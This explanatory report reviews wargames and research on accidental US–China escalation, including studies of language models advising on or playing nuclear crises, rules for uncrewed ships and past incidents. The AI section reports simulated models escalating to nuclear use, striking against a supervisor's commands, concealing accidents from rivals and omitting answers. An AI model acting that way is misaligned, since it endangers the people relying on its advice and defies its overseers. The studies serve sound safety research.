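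RAND has suggested giving players in later sessions the ability to analyse and attribute the attack quickly. Comparing these players with others who lack it would show whether better forensics changes decisions. In a more demanding version, organisers would tell some groups that analysts are 60 percent sure China is responsible, and other groups that analysts are 90 percent sure. If both sets mobilised around Taiwan equally often, faster forensics alone would do little to prevent a war over an accident.

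## Games in which language models make the decisions

People made the important decisions in the exercises above. Researchers have also run games about the same kind of crisis in which language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make the decisions. An officer who has to brief the president an hour after a misfire may ask a model to summarise the reports and suggest responses. If the model tends to recommend force, its advice could help turn an accident into a war.

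"No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Kenneth Payne of King's College London says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but models already advise human strategists. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* gives two technical reasons for governments to make nuclear decisions themselves: an enemy could manipulate the data a model receives, and there is little relevant data to train it on. The article warns that AI could already be making people more likely to choose war.

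Most of this research builds on *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which had five models play the leaders of rival countries. All five escalated to some degree, in ways that were hard to predict. The models tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues later got similar results with 12 newer models, and saw nuclear strikes that went against a supervisor's commands.

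### Models in the experts' seats

Lamparth and colleagues had three OpenAI models, all long out of date, play the Hoover game, in which an American AI weapon kills Chinese militia crews by mistake. In each game, one model wrote the whole discussion among six imaginary advisers and then chose the team's actions. The researchers ran 80 games for each setup.

GPT-3.5 chose 5 of the 21 possible actions more or less often than the human experts did, by a statistically significant margin. GPT-4 did so for 11 actions and GPT-4o for 12. Chance alone would produce about one such difference in 21, so all three models played differently from the experts.

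GPT-3.5 looks the most human by number of matches, but it was also more likely than the two newer models to fire at Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon shoot automatically. Counting matches gives an order to open fire the same weight as an order to increase weapons production.

When the researchers added the president's priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o only became less likely to give some of the hold-fire orders.

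The imaginary advisers hardly ever disagreed, even when the researchers told the model that the advisers had to reach an agreement through discussion. Describing every adviser as a "strict pacifist" or as an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to the team's choices. This is a serious problem for replacing human players with models, because a wargame is partly meant to show how different people handle the same crisis. Longer discussions generally led to more aggressive choices.

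### Twenty-one nuclear crises

The most widely reported study is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

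In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached what Payne calls tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself. In 16 games, at least one side threatened strategic nuclear strikes on cities. Full-scale nuclear war happened three times.

The 95 percent figure may be slightly too high because Payne counts every option from "limited nuclear use" upwards, including two that are only threats. A model that threatened cities without using a nuclear weapon would therefore count as having used one.

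No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or withdrawal. The mildest option they chose was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which made up about 7 percent of choices. The opponent backed down after nuclear use in only 4 of 28 cases.

The rules reward this kind of play. Territory shifts towards whichever side takes the more forceful action, and a big enough lead wins the game. A threat to destroy cities counts for much less until someone has used a nuclear weapon. Both sides lose military forces in the fighting, but the scoring doesn't penalise them for killing civilians. Some of the briefings also encourage forceful play. One tells players that whoever strikes first will probably survive and whoever hesitates faces annihilation.

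Payne answers this objection by noting that models with the same briefings behaved very differently, so the rules can't be the whole explanation. In a scenario about keeping allies' trust, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns. GPT-5.2 played the same scenario against itself for 40 turns and never went further than announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

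GPT-5.2 played very differently in scenarios with a deadline. Without one, it crossed the tactical line in 17 percent of its games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it crossed the line in every game and won 75 percent of them. But Payne's scenarios with and without deadlines also differed in other ways. In two of the four with deadlines, players also learned that their country or government might not survive, which could have had a similar effect.

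### Accidents that no model admitted

Payne's game also tested how models handle accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing that action with one up to three steps more severe. The game told that model the change was an accident but showed its rival only the resulting action.

Forty-six accidents happened across 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted the models to consider telling their rival about an accident, but none did. Some tried to take advantage of the accidents. After one, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its rival might now believe GPT-5.2 was willing to escalate unpredictably. The rival models treated accidents as deliberate aggression.

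Two of the three full-scale nuclear wars began when an accident escalated a move by GPT-5.2. The model had chosen a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other, and the accidents turned both into attacks on cities. In each game, it had already escalated far enough for an accident to cause full-scale war.

This is closer to the central problem of an AI misfire than anything in the Hoover game, where the players all knew the weapon had malfunctioned. But Payne's accidents only made actions that were already nuclear more severe, so they are weak evidence about a stray shot in a tense but peaceful standoff. The victims' suspicion was also fairly reasonable, since Gemini, for instance, went well beyond what it had announced on about a quarter of its turns.

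The lack of disclosure is more worrying. After a real misfire, telling the other government quickly is probably one of the most useful things a president can do, so an adviser that never suggests it would be a bad one. Payne can't say whether the models treated ambiguity as an advantage or didn't treat disclosure as a serious option.

### Does the escalation come from the model or the game?

Panda and Reddie call it a category error to treat these exercises as wargames, because wargames exist to study human judgement and a game between models only produces data about models. Payne largely agrees, and describes his subject as "machine psychology". The objection is a good reason not to use his results to predict what Washington or Beijing would do, but a weaker reason not to use them to find out what kind of advice a model might give.

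Panda and Reddie also suggest why models escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept a defeat or end a war after limited nuclear use. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private meetings that never become training data. A model trained on the public record would therefore get a distorted picture.

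League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, offer a different explanation. They expected their own game to escalate, but it didn't. Two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, faced a crisis over a disputed border, and the models playing them set their own goals and described their moves in their own words. The models avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the models avoided war again, this time without any demonstrations.

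In the third version, the designers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suggest that escalation depends on the game's objectives rather than on the model's disposition. They played each version only a few times and acknowledge that they can't tell the two explanations apart. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since it had no set goals and no menu, and either difference could explain the calmer start.

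A few games are enough to show that models don't use nuclear weapons under every design. If they used them in 95 percent of games whatever the design, the chance of two games in a row without nuclear use would be only 1 in 400. The first two versions are therefore evidence against the idea that training texts make models escalate in any crisis. But the texts may still matter once a model has orders to win, since most of the training text about winning a nuclear crisis involves making threats.

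### The cautious council and the invasion

In the George Mason University game, Jaffer and Jones had GPT-4 play nine senior officials, while nine people played the same roles in another room. Both teams had three turns of about 40 minutes. GPT-4 played more cautiously than the people did. The Americans playing China seized two small islands, as a step towards invading Taiwan, when they faced GPT-4 but not when they faced the human team.

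The human team and GPT-4 differed on the first turn, when Chinese ships surrounded a disabled American destroyer. The human team authorised lethal force if the fleet needed it to reach the ship. GPT-4 told the fleet to respond only to direct threats against American forces, and recommended high-level talks. When China later blocked trade routes, the human team threatened to escort merchant ships through the strait. GPT-4 proposed sanctions on some Chinese commanders, limited trade restrictions and more diplomatic pressure.

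The human team privately decided not to use force to defend the two islands, but it warned Beijing that taking them would be a major escalation and that the United States would defend the main island of Taiwan. GPT-4 condemned China's actions without saying what would happen if they continued. The China team may therefore have responded to how clearly each stated its limits rather than to how aggressive it was.

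This was a single comparison, and a China team that tossed a coin to decide whether to attack each opponent would have produced the same result one time in four. The comparison therefore does not show that cautious advice invites an invasion.

The game is better evidence about how people might use a model. GPT-4 suggested evacuation plans and a public information campaign that the human team hadn't considered. The human players said afterwards that they would probably have considered such ideas, and often adopted them, if an assistant had raised them. But GPT-4 didn't answer some of the questions it was asked. In a crisis, a missing answer could do as much harm as a bad one, especially if nobody notices the omission.

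In NSI's later *Playing the Adversary* (2026), an AI-powered opponent faces NATO in an Arctic conflict with Russia, and the exercise tests whether experts find its behaviour realistic. An AI opponent could avoid some of the biases of Americans who play a foreign government, but it might replace them with biases from the model's training texts.

### Larger tests of newer models

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) was a much larger test, which put 151 scenarios to eight models from American and Chinese companies. Benjamin Jensen also led the CSIS trial on knowing a rival's AI. Half the scenarios were crises in which the model had to advise a country whether to hold back, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. Each model answered every version of every question five times, for about 380,000 answers in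 total.

In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers. Threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model. GPT-5.2 was used in both this test and Payne's, so differences between models can't fully explain why the results seem so different.

Part of the gap comes from what the two studies count. Payne's 95 percent is a share of whole games, each with about 30 choices, while the 2 percent is a share of single answers. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, about 45 percent of games that long would include it at least once. Payne reports 28 choices at or above limited nuclear use before the final turn. Even if both sides made such a choice on the final turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of roughly 650 choices, or 11 percent. The models in Payne's games were still more willing to use nuclear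 weapons, but the gap is much smaller than the 95 and 2 percent figures suggest.

For someone relying on a model's advice, inconsistency may be the bigger problem. All five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of questions, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some answers and something milder in others. An officer who asked only once could therefore pass on a recommendation that the model would contradict if asked again.

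Advice also depended on which country was asking. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, and in 10 percent when advising the United States. This gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy rather than bias. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. American and Chinese staffs might therefore get different advice from the same model, even if they gave it the same facts.

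Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six recent models with American students in four simulations, one of them about the United States, China and Taiwan. The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round, but only 16 to 33 percent in the second. Each decision had between three and six options, so random guessing would do about as well as the models did in the second round. (Two groups of students might not have agreed with each other either.)

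Like the students, every model also chose more severe actions in the second round. The models explained their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation, so officials who read only the explanations might not notice that the advice was becoming harsher.

### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in what they asked the models to achieve and in how the models could answer.

| Study | Goal | Form of answer | Result |
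|---|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and colleagues | Follow the president's priorities | Any number of actions from a list | Partial match with experts |
| Jaffer and Jones | Advise the president | Written advice and a checklist | More cautious than people |
| Payne | Win a contest over territory | One of 30 options per turn | Nuclear use in nearly every game |
| League and Dawson, versions 1 and 2 | Set by the players | Moves in their own words | No war |
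| League and Dawson, version 3 | Red must settle the dispute on its terms | Moves in their own words | Nuclear use |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a named country | One of five options, once | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

The goal looks like the most important difference. Models used nuclear weapons most readily when they had something to win and no reward for compromise. League and Dawson's third version is the most direct evidence, because it changed little besides the goal, but it needs many more runs.

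The menu of options given to the models probably matters less. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the listed options in a small follow-up test, the models did so in 19 percent of answers about crises, usually proposing a mixture of existing options, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A lack of peaceful options can't explain Payne's results either, since his menu had eight kinds of concession and no model chose any of them.

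The scenario and the choice of model also matter. GPT-4's caution in the George Mason game is less surprising given the Hoover comparison, in which all three models were more likely than the experts to order the fleet to hold fire unless fired upon. Both games began with a standoff at sea in which no one had died, whereas Payne's games began with two nuclear powers already competing for territory.

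The referee can also cause escalation. In an open-ended game, a model may write both what a country attempts and what happens next. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, calls one resulting failure "escalation-through-adjudication". For example, a country could cautiously order a ship to shadow a patrol boat, and the model acting as referee could write that the two collided. Matlin argues that no game run this way should influence policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit.

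None of these comparisons measures how much a model's advice changes what a human official decides. Researchers could test this with the Hoover game by giving only some teams a model's recommendations after the misfire and keeping everything else the same. If the advised teams attacked more often, that would be much better evidence of danger than a simulated nuclear war between two language models.

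## The CNAS exercise testing rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft

In the games so far, crises begin with no agreement on how uncrewed ships and aircraft should behave around each other. In 2023, CNAS held an exercise in Washington to test whether such an agreement would help. It drafted several sets of confidence-building measures and asked groups of experts how a crisis with China would go if one set had already been in force. Thomas Shugart, the retired submarine officer who led the project, concluded in *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) that the measures might do little in a full-blown crisis but could make one less likely.

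### The Spratly Islands in 2030

Schneider ran the exercise as the last part of a workshop. In the scenario, set in 2030, China is holding live-fire drills in the Spratly Islands, a group in the South China Sea that several countries claim. The United States sends a carrier strike group to support the Philippines. Both sides have deployed large numbers of uncrewed submarines, surface vessels and aircraft, and war seems close.

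The forces were plausible in the near term. Shortly before the workshop, the Pentagon had announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months.

Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* is an eyewitness account of the exercise from a charity that had put $100,000 into the project. The participants included current and former senior US policymakers, serving and retired senior officers, diplomats, academics, and experts from leading AI companies. One participant thought people had spent more hours that day on confidence-building measures (CBMs) for uncrewed systems than in all the time before.

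The participants split into groups and imagined how the crisis might develop, depending on which measures were in place when it began. This resembles the treatments in the Hoover and CSIS experiments, but a one-day workshop can't produce enough groups to show which measures work best. Neither Founders Pledge nor Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, a news report based on early access to the study, describes how the groups' decisions differed.

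The participants had also just spent a session discussing the strengths and weaknesses of the draft measures. That suited the day's purpose of finding flaws in the proposal, but it made the exercise a poor guide to how officers would use the rules in a real crisis. Most officers would know the rules from a training course and would never have heard the arguments against them.

### Rules written for ships with crews

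Most rules of this kind are modeled on the Incidents at Sea agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. It relied heavily on collision rules and radio signals that sailors already knew. Collisions and near-collisions between the two navies became rarer and less severe, but they never stopped. In February 1988, two Soviet warships reportedly bumped US Navy vessels.

The United States and China have two similar bilateral agreements, a 2014 memorandum on encounters at sea and in the air and a 2015 supplement on encounters between aircraft. Both countries also accept the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), which naval leaders from 21 countries approved in April 2014. CUES is voluntary and covers only naval vessels in the western Pacific, but NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, considered it a major breakthrough because China had accepted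 common rules with other navies.

These agreements work badly for uncrewed vessels, partly because of how they define a warship. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines one as a ship under a commissioned officer and "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". The 2014 memorandum adopts that definition, so it appears not to cover uncrewed warships.

The memorandum's detailed rules also assume that someone is aboard. Commanders should not shine lights at another ship's bridge or lasers at its personnel, but there is no equivalent rule against blinding a drone's cameras or jamming its control link. Ships are supposed to talk on set radio frequencies, which an uncrewed boat may have no equipment to use. Neither side may board or salvage the other's military vessels without consent, but that protection may not cover a drone boat if it doesn't count as a military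 vessel. The collision regulations that bind all shipping have the same problem, since they require, for instance, a constant lookout and give duties to a ship's master.

In March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then struck it, and the drone crashed. Shugart points out that the fighter's conduct would have violated the American–Russian Incidents at Sea agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

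Washington could try to solve the problem through legal interpretation. The US Navy's legal handbook treats remote control as a form of manning, so a drone boat can be a warship with nobody aboard. Warships have sovereign immunity, so other countries may not seize or search them.

Mark Valencia, a scholar at China's National Institute for South China Sea Studies, rejects the American position in *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules* (2022), arguing that calling a drone a warship does not make it one. He doubts that the many drones that carry neither people nor cargo even count as vessels. CIMSEC's *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships* supports the American position, arguing that the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, already treats autonomous ships as ships.

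The American reading is reasonable, since a remote operator can be under military discipline just as a sailor can. But a rule for encounters only works if both sides think it applies. If Beijing doesn't accept that a drone boat is a warship, a Chinese crew could still haul one out of the water despite the American legal argument.

### From a declaration to a negotiated agreement

CNAS worked out three ways to close these gaps. In the simplest, the United States would announce that it will apply the 2014 and 2015 agreements and CUES to its own uncrewed systems, whatever China does. Allies and partners could join, and CNAS suggests nine, including Japan, the Philippines, France and Indonesia.

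The second option is a short negotiation with China. The two governments would add a few lines to existing agreements to explicitly cover uncrewed vessels and aircraft. They would also promise to follow international collision rules as far as practicable until new rules are in place.

The most ambitious option is a set of new agreements with China. They would include:

- **Working frequencies.** Where feasible, a crewed ship or aircraft could reach an uncrewed one, or its operators, on a radio frequency that both sides know.
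- **No blinding.** Neither side would interfere with the sensors that the other's uncrewed systems use to navigate and avoid collisions, or with their control links.
- **A loss-of-control signal.** Operators would tell the other side when a machine has "gone rogue" and they can no longer direct it.
- **Unarmed zones.** In some areas, both sides would operate only unarmed uncrewed systems. Shugart thinks neither government would accept permanent zones, so either military could announce them when tensions rise.
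- **No nuclear weapons.** Neither side would put nuclear weapons on uncrewed ships, aircraft or submarines.

The workshop also considered whether governments should declare a "shoot second" posture, in which armed autonomous systems return fire but never fire first.

CNAS recommends doing all three in order, starting with the declaration. An early declaration could set the terms of later talks, and once several navies follow a rule, a country that refuses it looks irresponsible. But Shugart acknowledges that Beijing may be more suspicious of rules that Washington wrote first. In his article, Valencia accuses the United States of making maritime law alone and calls for negotiation with China and Russia, which suggests that Shugart's concern is justified.

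### Half a rung on the escalation ladder

Most of these measures protect uncrewed systems from attack or interference, but the exercise suggested that a government might want to be able to attack those systems in a serious crisis.

A captain who wants to push back against a rival navy has few choices between a warning and a shot that kills people. Firing on an uncrewed ship or aircraft is another option. If China shoots down an American drone, it destroys something valuable and shows that it is serious, but the United States has no deaths to avenge. Shugart calls this a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder. Governments could use it to pressure each other and still step back, so one or both might set the rules aside when they most wanted that option.

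He compares the effect to the stability–instability paradox, originally the idea that nuclear weapons discourage large wars but make small clashes safer to start. If drones make clashes ten times as common, each clash must be less than a tenth as likely to escalate for the region to be safer.

Two real cases offer some evidence for the half-rung. The United States did not retaliate with force after it lost the Reaper. In December 2016, China's navy seized an underwater drone that a US Navy survey ship, the Bowditch, was operating off the Philippines. According to Schmitt and Goddard, Washington protested that the drone was a sovereign immune vessel, and China returned it about five days later. Neither case arose during a military standoff like the one in the exercise, so they show only that a government can tolerate the loss of a drone in calmer times.

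In RAND's 2020 game, China's attacks on uncrewed targets eventually led the allies to sink a crewed submarine, which suggests it is risky to rely on such attacks as a smaller step in escalation.

Losing some drones could do more military harm than losing a patrol boat. After the CSIS trial, Jensen and colleagues raised the danger that destroying the drones that track submarines could leave the other side's fleet partly blind.

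CNAS tries to accommodate the half-rung by letting either side exempt its uncrewed systems from the rules at any time, for as long as it needs. Only the ban on nuclear weapons would stay in force. This makes governments more likely to sign, but the rules could be suspended on the day of a crisis. Announcing an exemption might also cause alarm, because the other side would have to guess whether only drones were about to become targets or crewed ships as well. An announcement would still be better than silently abandoning the rules, because the other navy would then go on assuming that a drone boat coming straight at it had malfunctioned.

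### What can a navy check from a distance?

China and the United States don't trust each other enough to accept rules on faith, so CNAS wants measures that each side can check for itself. It considers a machine's position, movements, lights, markings and broadcasts checkable, along with its weapons when they are visible. Ships can compare the identity and position a drone boat broadcasts with their own radar data.

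Observers can't see some of the most important facts about an uncrewed boat because they are in its software. An autonomous boat looks the same as a remotely piloted one. Jamming the radio link might reveal the difference, because a boat with no autonomy may stop working properly, but by then the two sides are probably fighting. Observers also can't see whether a boat would fire on a ship that came too close. Its owner may be unclear too, because several countries can buy the same model and private companies operate some vessels for navies under contract.

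The table below applies this distinction to the measures.

| Measure | What the other side could check | What it would have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Working frequency | Whether anyone answers | Whether a person or a program is answering |
| No blinding or jamming | Whether its own sensors and links are working | Who caused any interference, and why |
| Loss-of-control signal | Whether the machine is behaving erratically | Whether its operators have really lost control |
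| Unarmed zone | Visible weapons, and whether the machine is in the zone | Hidden weapons, and how many machines are there |
| "Shoot second" posture | Whether the machine has fired first so far | How it would react to a future threat |
| No nuclear weapons | Very little | Whether a weapon is aboard |

The nuclear ban therefore fails the project's own test. It could still be useful, because any country that secretly broke it would risk losing a nuclear weapon at sea, which neither navy has an obvious reason to want. One expert told CNAS that a promise about uncrewed platforms might also conflict with the Pentagon's policy of not discussing whether specific ships or aircraft carry nuclear weapons.

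Better reporting could reduce uncertainty about the number of machines. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, found 60 programmes for uncrewed maritime systems in 17 countries between 2019 and 2024, and over 40 attacks using such systems. In *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare*, García García, Grand-Clément and Holtom (2025) call for governments to report these systems in the UN Register of Conventional Arms, an annual record mainly of weapons that countries import and export. This would give Beijing and Washington a better idea of what is on the market, but a captain couldn't use the register to find out how many boats are over the horizon.

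Compliance with the rules is also easiest to check when little is at stake. Two navies can watch each other's drone boats for years and learn that the boats reliably give way, but those observations are much less useful for predicting what the boats will do after someone loads new software for a war.

### A drone boat heads for a destroyer

Suppose a US destroyer is near the Spratly Islands when a Chinese uncrewed boat five nautical miles away turns towards it at 30 knots. If the destroyer stays where it is, the boat will reach it in ten minutes.

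Without new rules, the officer on watch calls the boat on the usual radio channel and gets no reply. The boat may be hostile, or it may not have a radio that uses that channel. The officer doesn't know whether anyone is steering it, or whether it belongs to the Chinese navy, a survey company or someone else.

The crew could jam the uncrewed boat's control link, since no rule clearly forbids this. But if an operator on shore was about to turn the boat around, jamming would prevent that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls dependence on a constant link to a human operator the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems. Without that link, the boat might stop, go home or continue on its last course, depending on how its makers programmed it. The boat is a mile away, and the captain has two minutes to decide whether to sink it.

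Under the rules, the boat broadcasts its identity and shows lights that mark it as uncrewed. The officer calls on the agreed frequency and reaches a Chinese operator, who turns the boat away or, if it doesn't respond, declares a loss of control. The destroyer then moves aside and doesn't interfere with the boat's control link, in case the operator can restore it. The captain may still have to sink the boat, but China would already have said it was out of control. That would make it harder for Beijing to call the shooting an unprovoked attack, and Washington would have less reason to describe the boat's approach that way.

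The rules would also make a close approach stronger evidence of an attack. Suppose 10 of 1,000 encounters like this are real attacks. If navies routinely harass each other with drones, perhaps half of the 990 harmless boats also come close, so the destroyer faces 505 close approaches, of which 2 percent are attacks. If both navies keep their distance unless something breaks, and faults bring 50 harmless boats close, one in six of the 60 close approaches is an attack.

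The loss-of-control signal helps the captain identify faults. If operators announce 40 of the 50 faults, the captain is left with 20 unexplained approaches, half of them attacks. That is far fewer than 505 and would make a real attack much easier to recognise. But the 10 harmless boats whose operators failed to signal in time would be in more danger than before, because the captain would have good reason to shoot.

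An attacker could also exploit the signal. If all 10 attackers falsely declared a loss of control to get closer, one in five such messages would come from an attacker, and captains would soon stop believing them. One remedy would be to treat the signal as permission to disable or sink the machine, so that an attacker would gain nothing by faking it. This rule would also settle in advance whether the destroyer was entitled to fire, which the two governments would otherwise dispute. Navies might hesitate to send a signal that gives up an expensive boat, so the rule would suit cheap machines better than large ones.

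All of this assumes the rules are in force. If China had exempted its drones that morning, the captain could learn nothing from silence on the agreed frequency, and the encounter would go much as it did without the rules.

### Would Beijing want these rules?

One objection to such rules is that China already breaks existing ones. CNAS cites several times when Chinese warships risked collision with American ships despite the 2014 memorandum. A broken rule can be worse than no rule, because the other side may see the violation as a reason to escalate and may lose trust in other agreements. Negotiating rules can also reduce trust.

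The 1972 agreement worked reasonably well even though the Soviet navy sometimes broke it, but both the United States and the Soviet Union wanted fewer collisions, and China may not. Shugart thinks Beijing tries to discourage American operations near its coast by making them seem dangerous. It also treats military communication links as a reward for good American behaviour. If he is right, an agreement that made American patrols safer would weaken Beijing's leverage.

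He also finds reason for optimism in Chinese military doctrine, which puts great weight on "effective control" of a crisis. Beijing can raise or lower the risk from fighter pilots it orders to fly too close to American aircraft, but not the risk from a drone boat with a software fault. It might therefore accept a loss-of-control signal more readily than limits on how closely its boats may approach, and an agreement on the signal alone would deal with much of the danger specific to machines.

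Verification could be harder for China to accept. CNAS reports that Chinese experts tend to see it as favouring the stronger side, and that some believe Washington misused arms-control inspections to open up Soviet society. American negotiators usually hope that verification will build trust, but China tends to want trust first. China also prefers multilateral arrangements to bilateral ones with the United States.

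These doubts weigh more against inspectors than against most of the measures here, because any nearby ship can see a drone boat's lights and listen to its broadcasts without boarding it or asking Beijing for anything. China's preference for larger groups also suggests starting with CUES, which it has already joined, instead of the two-country memorandum.

None of the measures would restrain a government that wants a confrontation. CNAS concedes that confidence-building measures probably wouldn't have prevented the loss of the Reaper drone in 2023, because the Russian pilot was interfering with it on purpose. Extending the Incidents at Sea agreement to drones would have made the pilot's behaviour a violation, but might not have changed it.

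Shugart told Breaking Defense that the United States would give up little by adopting the rules alone, because it would probably program its machines to follow them anyway. He added that even if Chinese drones behaved erratically, American ones would not add to the confusion. According to Breaking Defense, the experts in the exercise also thought a unilateral declaration would be worthwhile.

If the machines would behave the same way without a declaration, declaring the rules can help only by letting Beijing learn them and come to rely on them. Chinese commanders couldn't inspect the software, but they could compare the declaration with what they saw American drones do. They might also exploit the rules. A Chinese crew that knows an American boat will always give way could force it to go wherever they liked. CNAS notes that a rival may harass an uncrewed system just to see how it reacts,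 and published rules would save the rival some of that effort. This is a reason to publish how the machines behave in ordinary traffic but keep their responses to an attack secret.

### Rules for cargo ships come first

The legal gap has begun to narrow for merchant ships. The IMO's first safety code for autonomous surface ships took effect on 1 July 2026, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more whose key functions are autonomous or remotely operated. The code is voluntary for now. The IMO plans to collect data on how it works, adopt a mandatory version in 2030 and bring that version into force in 2032.

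This is slower than CNAS expected in early 2024, when the IMO was planning a voluntary version for 2025 and a binding one for 2028. The delay matters because Shugart's short negotiated option relies on both navies following international guidance as it appears. The code also provides little guidance for the encounter near the Spratly Islands, because a small armed drone boat is not a cargo ship and is usually well under 500 tons.

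Its main value for navies may be indirect. The 1972 agreement borrowed collision rules that merchant sailors already followed routinely, and CNAS thinks new military rules are more likely to succeed if they also borrow from civilian practice. Once autonomous cargo ships have standard ways to show that they are uncrewed and to answer a radio call, Washington and Beijing could adopt those for their warships without either accepting the other's draft. The legal status of uncrewed military vessels was still unsettled in December 2025. That month, a paper by Baker (2025) for a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory examined how far using these vessels for coercion short of war challenges the law of the sea.

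## How real US–China accidents and AI incidents compare with the games

Most of the games assume that an accident between the United States and China would escalate and that the two governments would struggle to talk to each other while it did. Three real crises allow a rough check of these assumptions. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed a Chinese embassy, in 2001 an American and a Chinese military plane collided, and in 2023 a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Communication went badly in all three, but none led to fighting.

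### Belgrade, 1999

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away. Its director, George Tenet, told Congress that summer that analysts had used a poor method to locate the agency. The databases used to check for such mistakes didn't have the embassy's current location, and none of the people who reviewed the target noticed the error.

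The 1999 US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is the nearest real counterpart to the misfire in the Hoover game, although the bombs worked as designed. Beijing did not believe the bombing was a mistake, but the Hoover players never had to find out whether it would believe that about the misfire.

President Bill Clinton called the bombing a tragic mistake the next day and tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin, who didn't take the call until 14 May. Chinese state media didn't report Clinton's apologies until 11 May. China suspended military exchanges, and crowds stoned the American embassy in Beijing and trapped the ambassador inside for days. In June Thomas Pickering, a senior American diplomat, took a detailed explanation to Beijing, but the Chinese government rejected it as unconvincing.

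The crisis ended even though the two governments never agreed on its cause. The United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and $28 million for the building. China paid $2.87 million for damage to American diplomatic property. By November the two governments had agreed on terms for China to join the World Trade Organization.

### Hainan, 2001

On 1 April 2001 a US Navy EP-3, a plane that collects radio and radar signals, collided with a Chinese fighter about 110 kilometres from the island of Hainan. The fighter crashed and its pilot, Wang Wei, died. The EP-3 made an emergency landing at a Chinese military airfield without permission, and China detained its 24 crew.

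American officials said Wang had flown recklessly close to a much slower plane, while Chinese officials said the American plane had suddenly turned into him. American officials spent much of the day calling Beijing without getting an answer, and about twelve hours passed before an assistant foreign minister met the US ambassador. American diplomats first saw the crew on the third day.

China wanted an apology, and the United States thought it had nothing to apologise for. They settled on a letter in which the United States said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing without clearance, but accepted no blame for the collision. The Chinese government's translation made it sound much more like an apology. China released the crew after 11 days and returned the plane in pieces in July.

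### The balloon, 2023

The Chinese balloon entered American airspace over Alaska on 28 January 2023. The Pentagon announced it on 2 February, and an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina two days later. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a call with the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe. Beijing refused, and its defence ministry said Washington had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

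Diplomats kept talking. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing, but he spoke to China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, the same day and met him in Munich two weeks later. The defence ministers did not have a full conversation until April 2024, after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to restore military contacts.

Beijing said winds had blown a civilian weather airship off course. This was roughly the loss-of-control signal that CNAS later proposed for uncrewed systems, but Beijing sent it on 3 February, after Americans had already seen the balloon over Montana, so it sounded like an excuse. In June the Pentagon said the balloon had not collected intelligence while crossing the country. That is consistent with an accident, but the Pentagon also said its own countermeasures had helped prevent collection.

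### Are accidents harmless, or were these ones mild?

These crises can be read as evidence that accidents rarely cause wars, because leaders who don't want a war can decline to start one. In *Avoiding the Abyss*, Swaine (2024) counts nine major political-military crises between the two countries since 1949. Only the Korean War became direct fighting, and China entered it on purpose. Breaks in communication didn't lead to war either, even when Jiang left Clinton waiting for most of a week and when the defence ministers went more than a year without a proper conversation.

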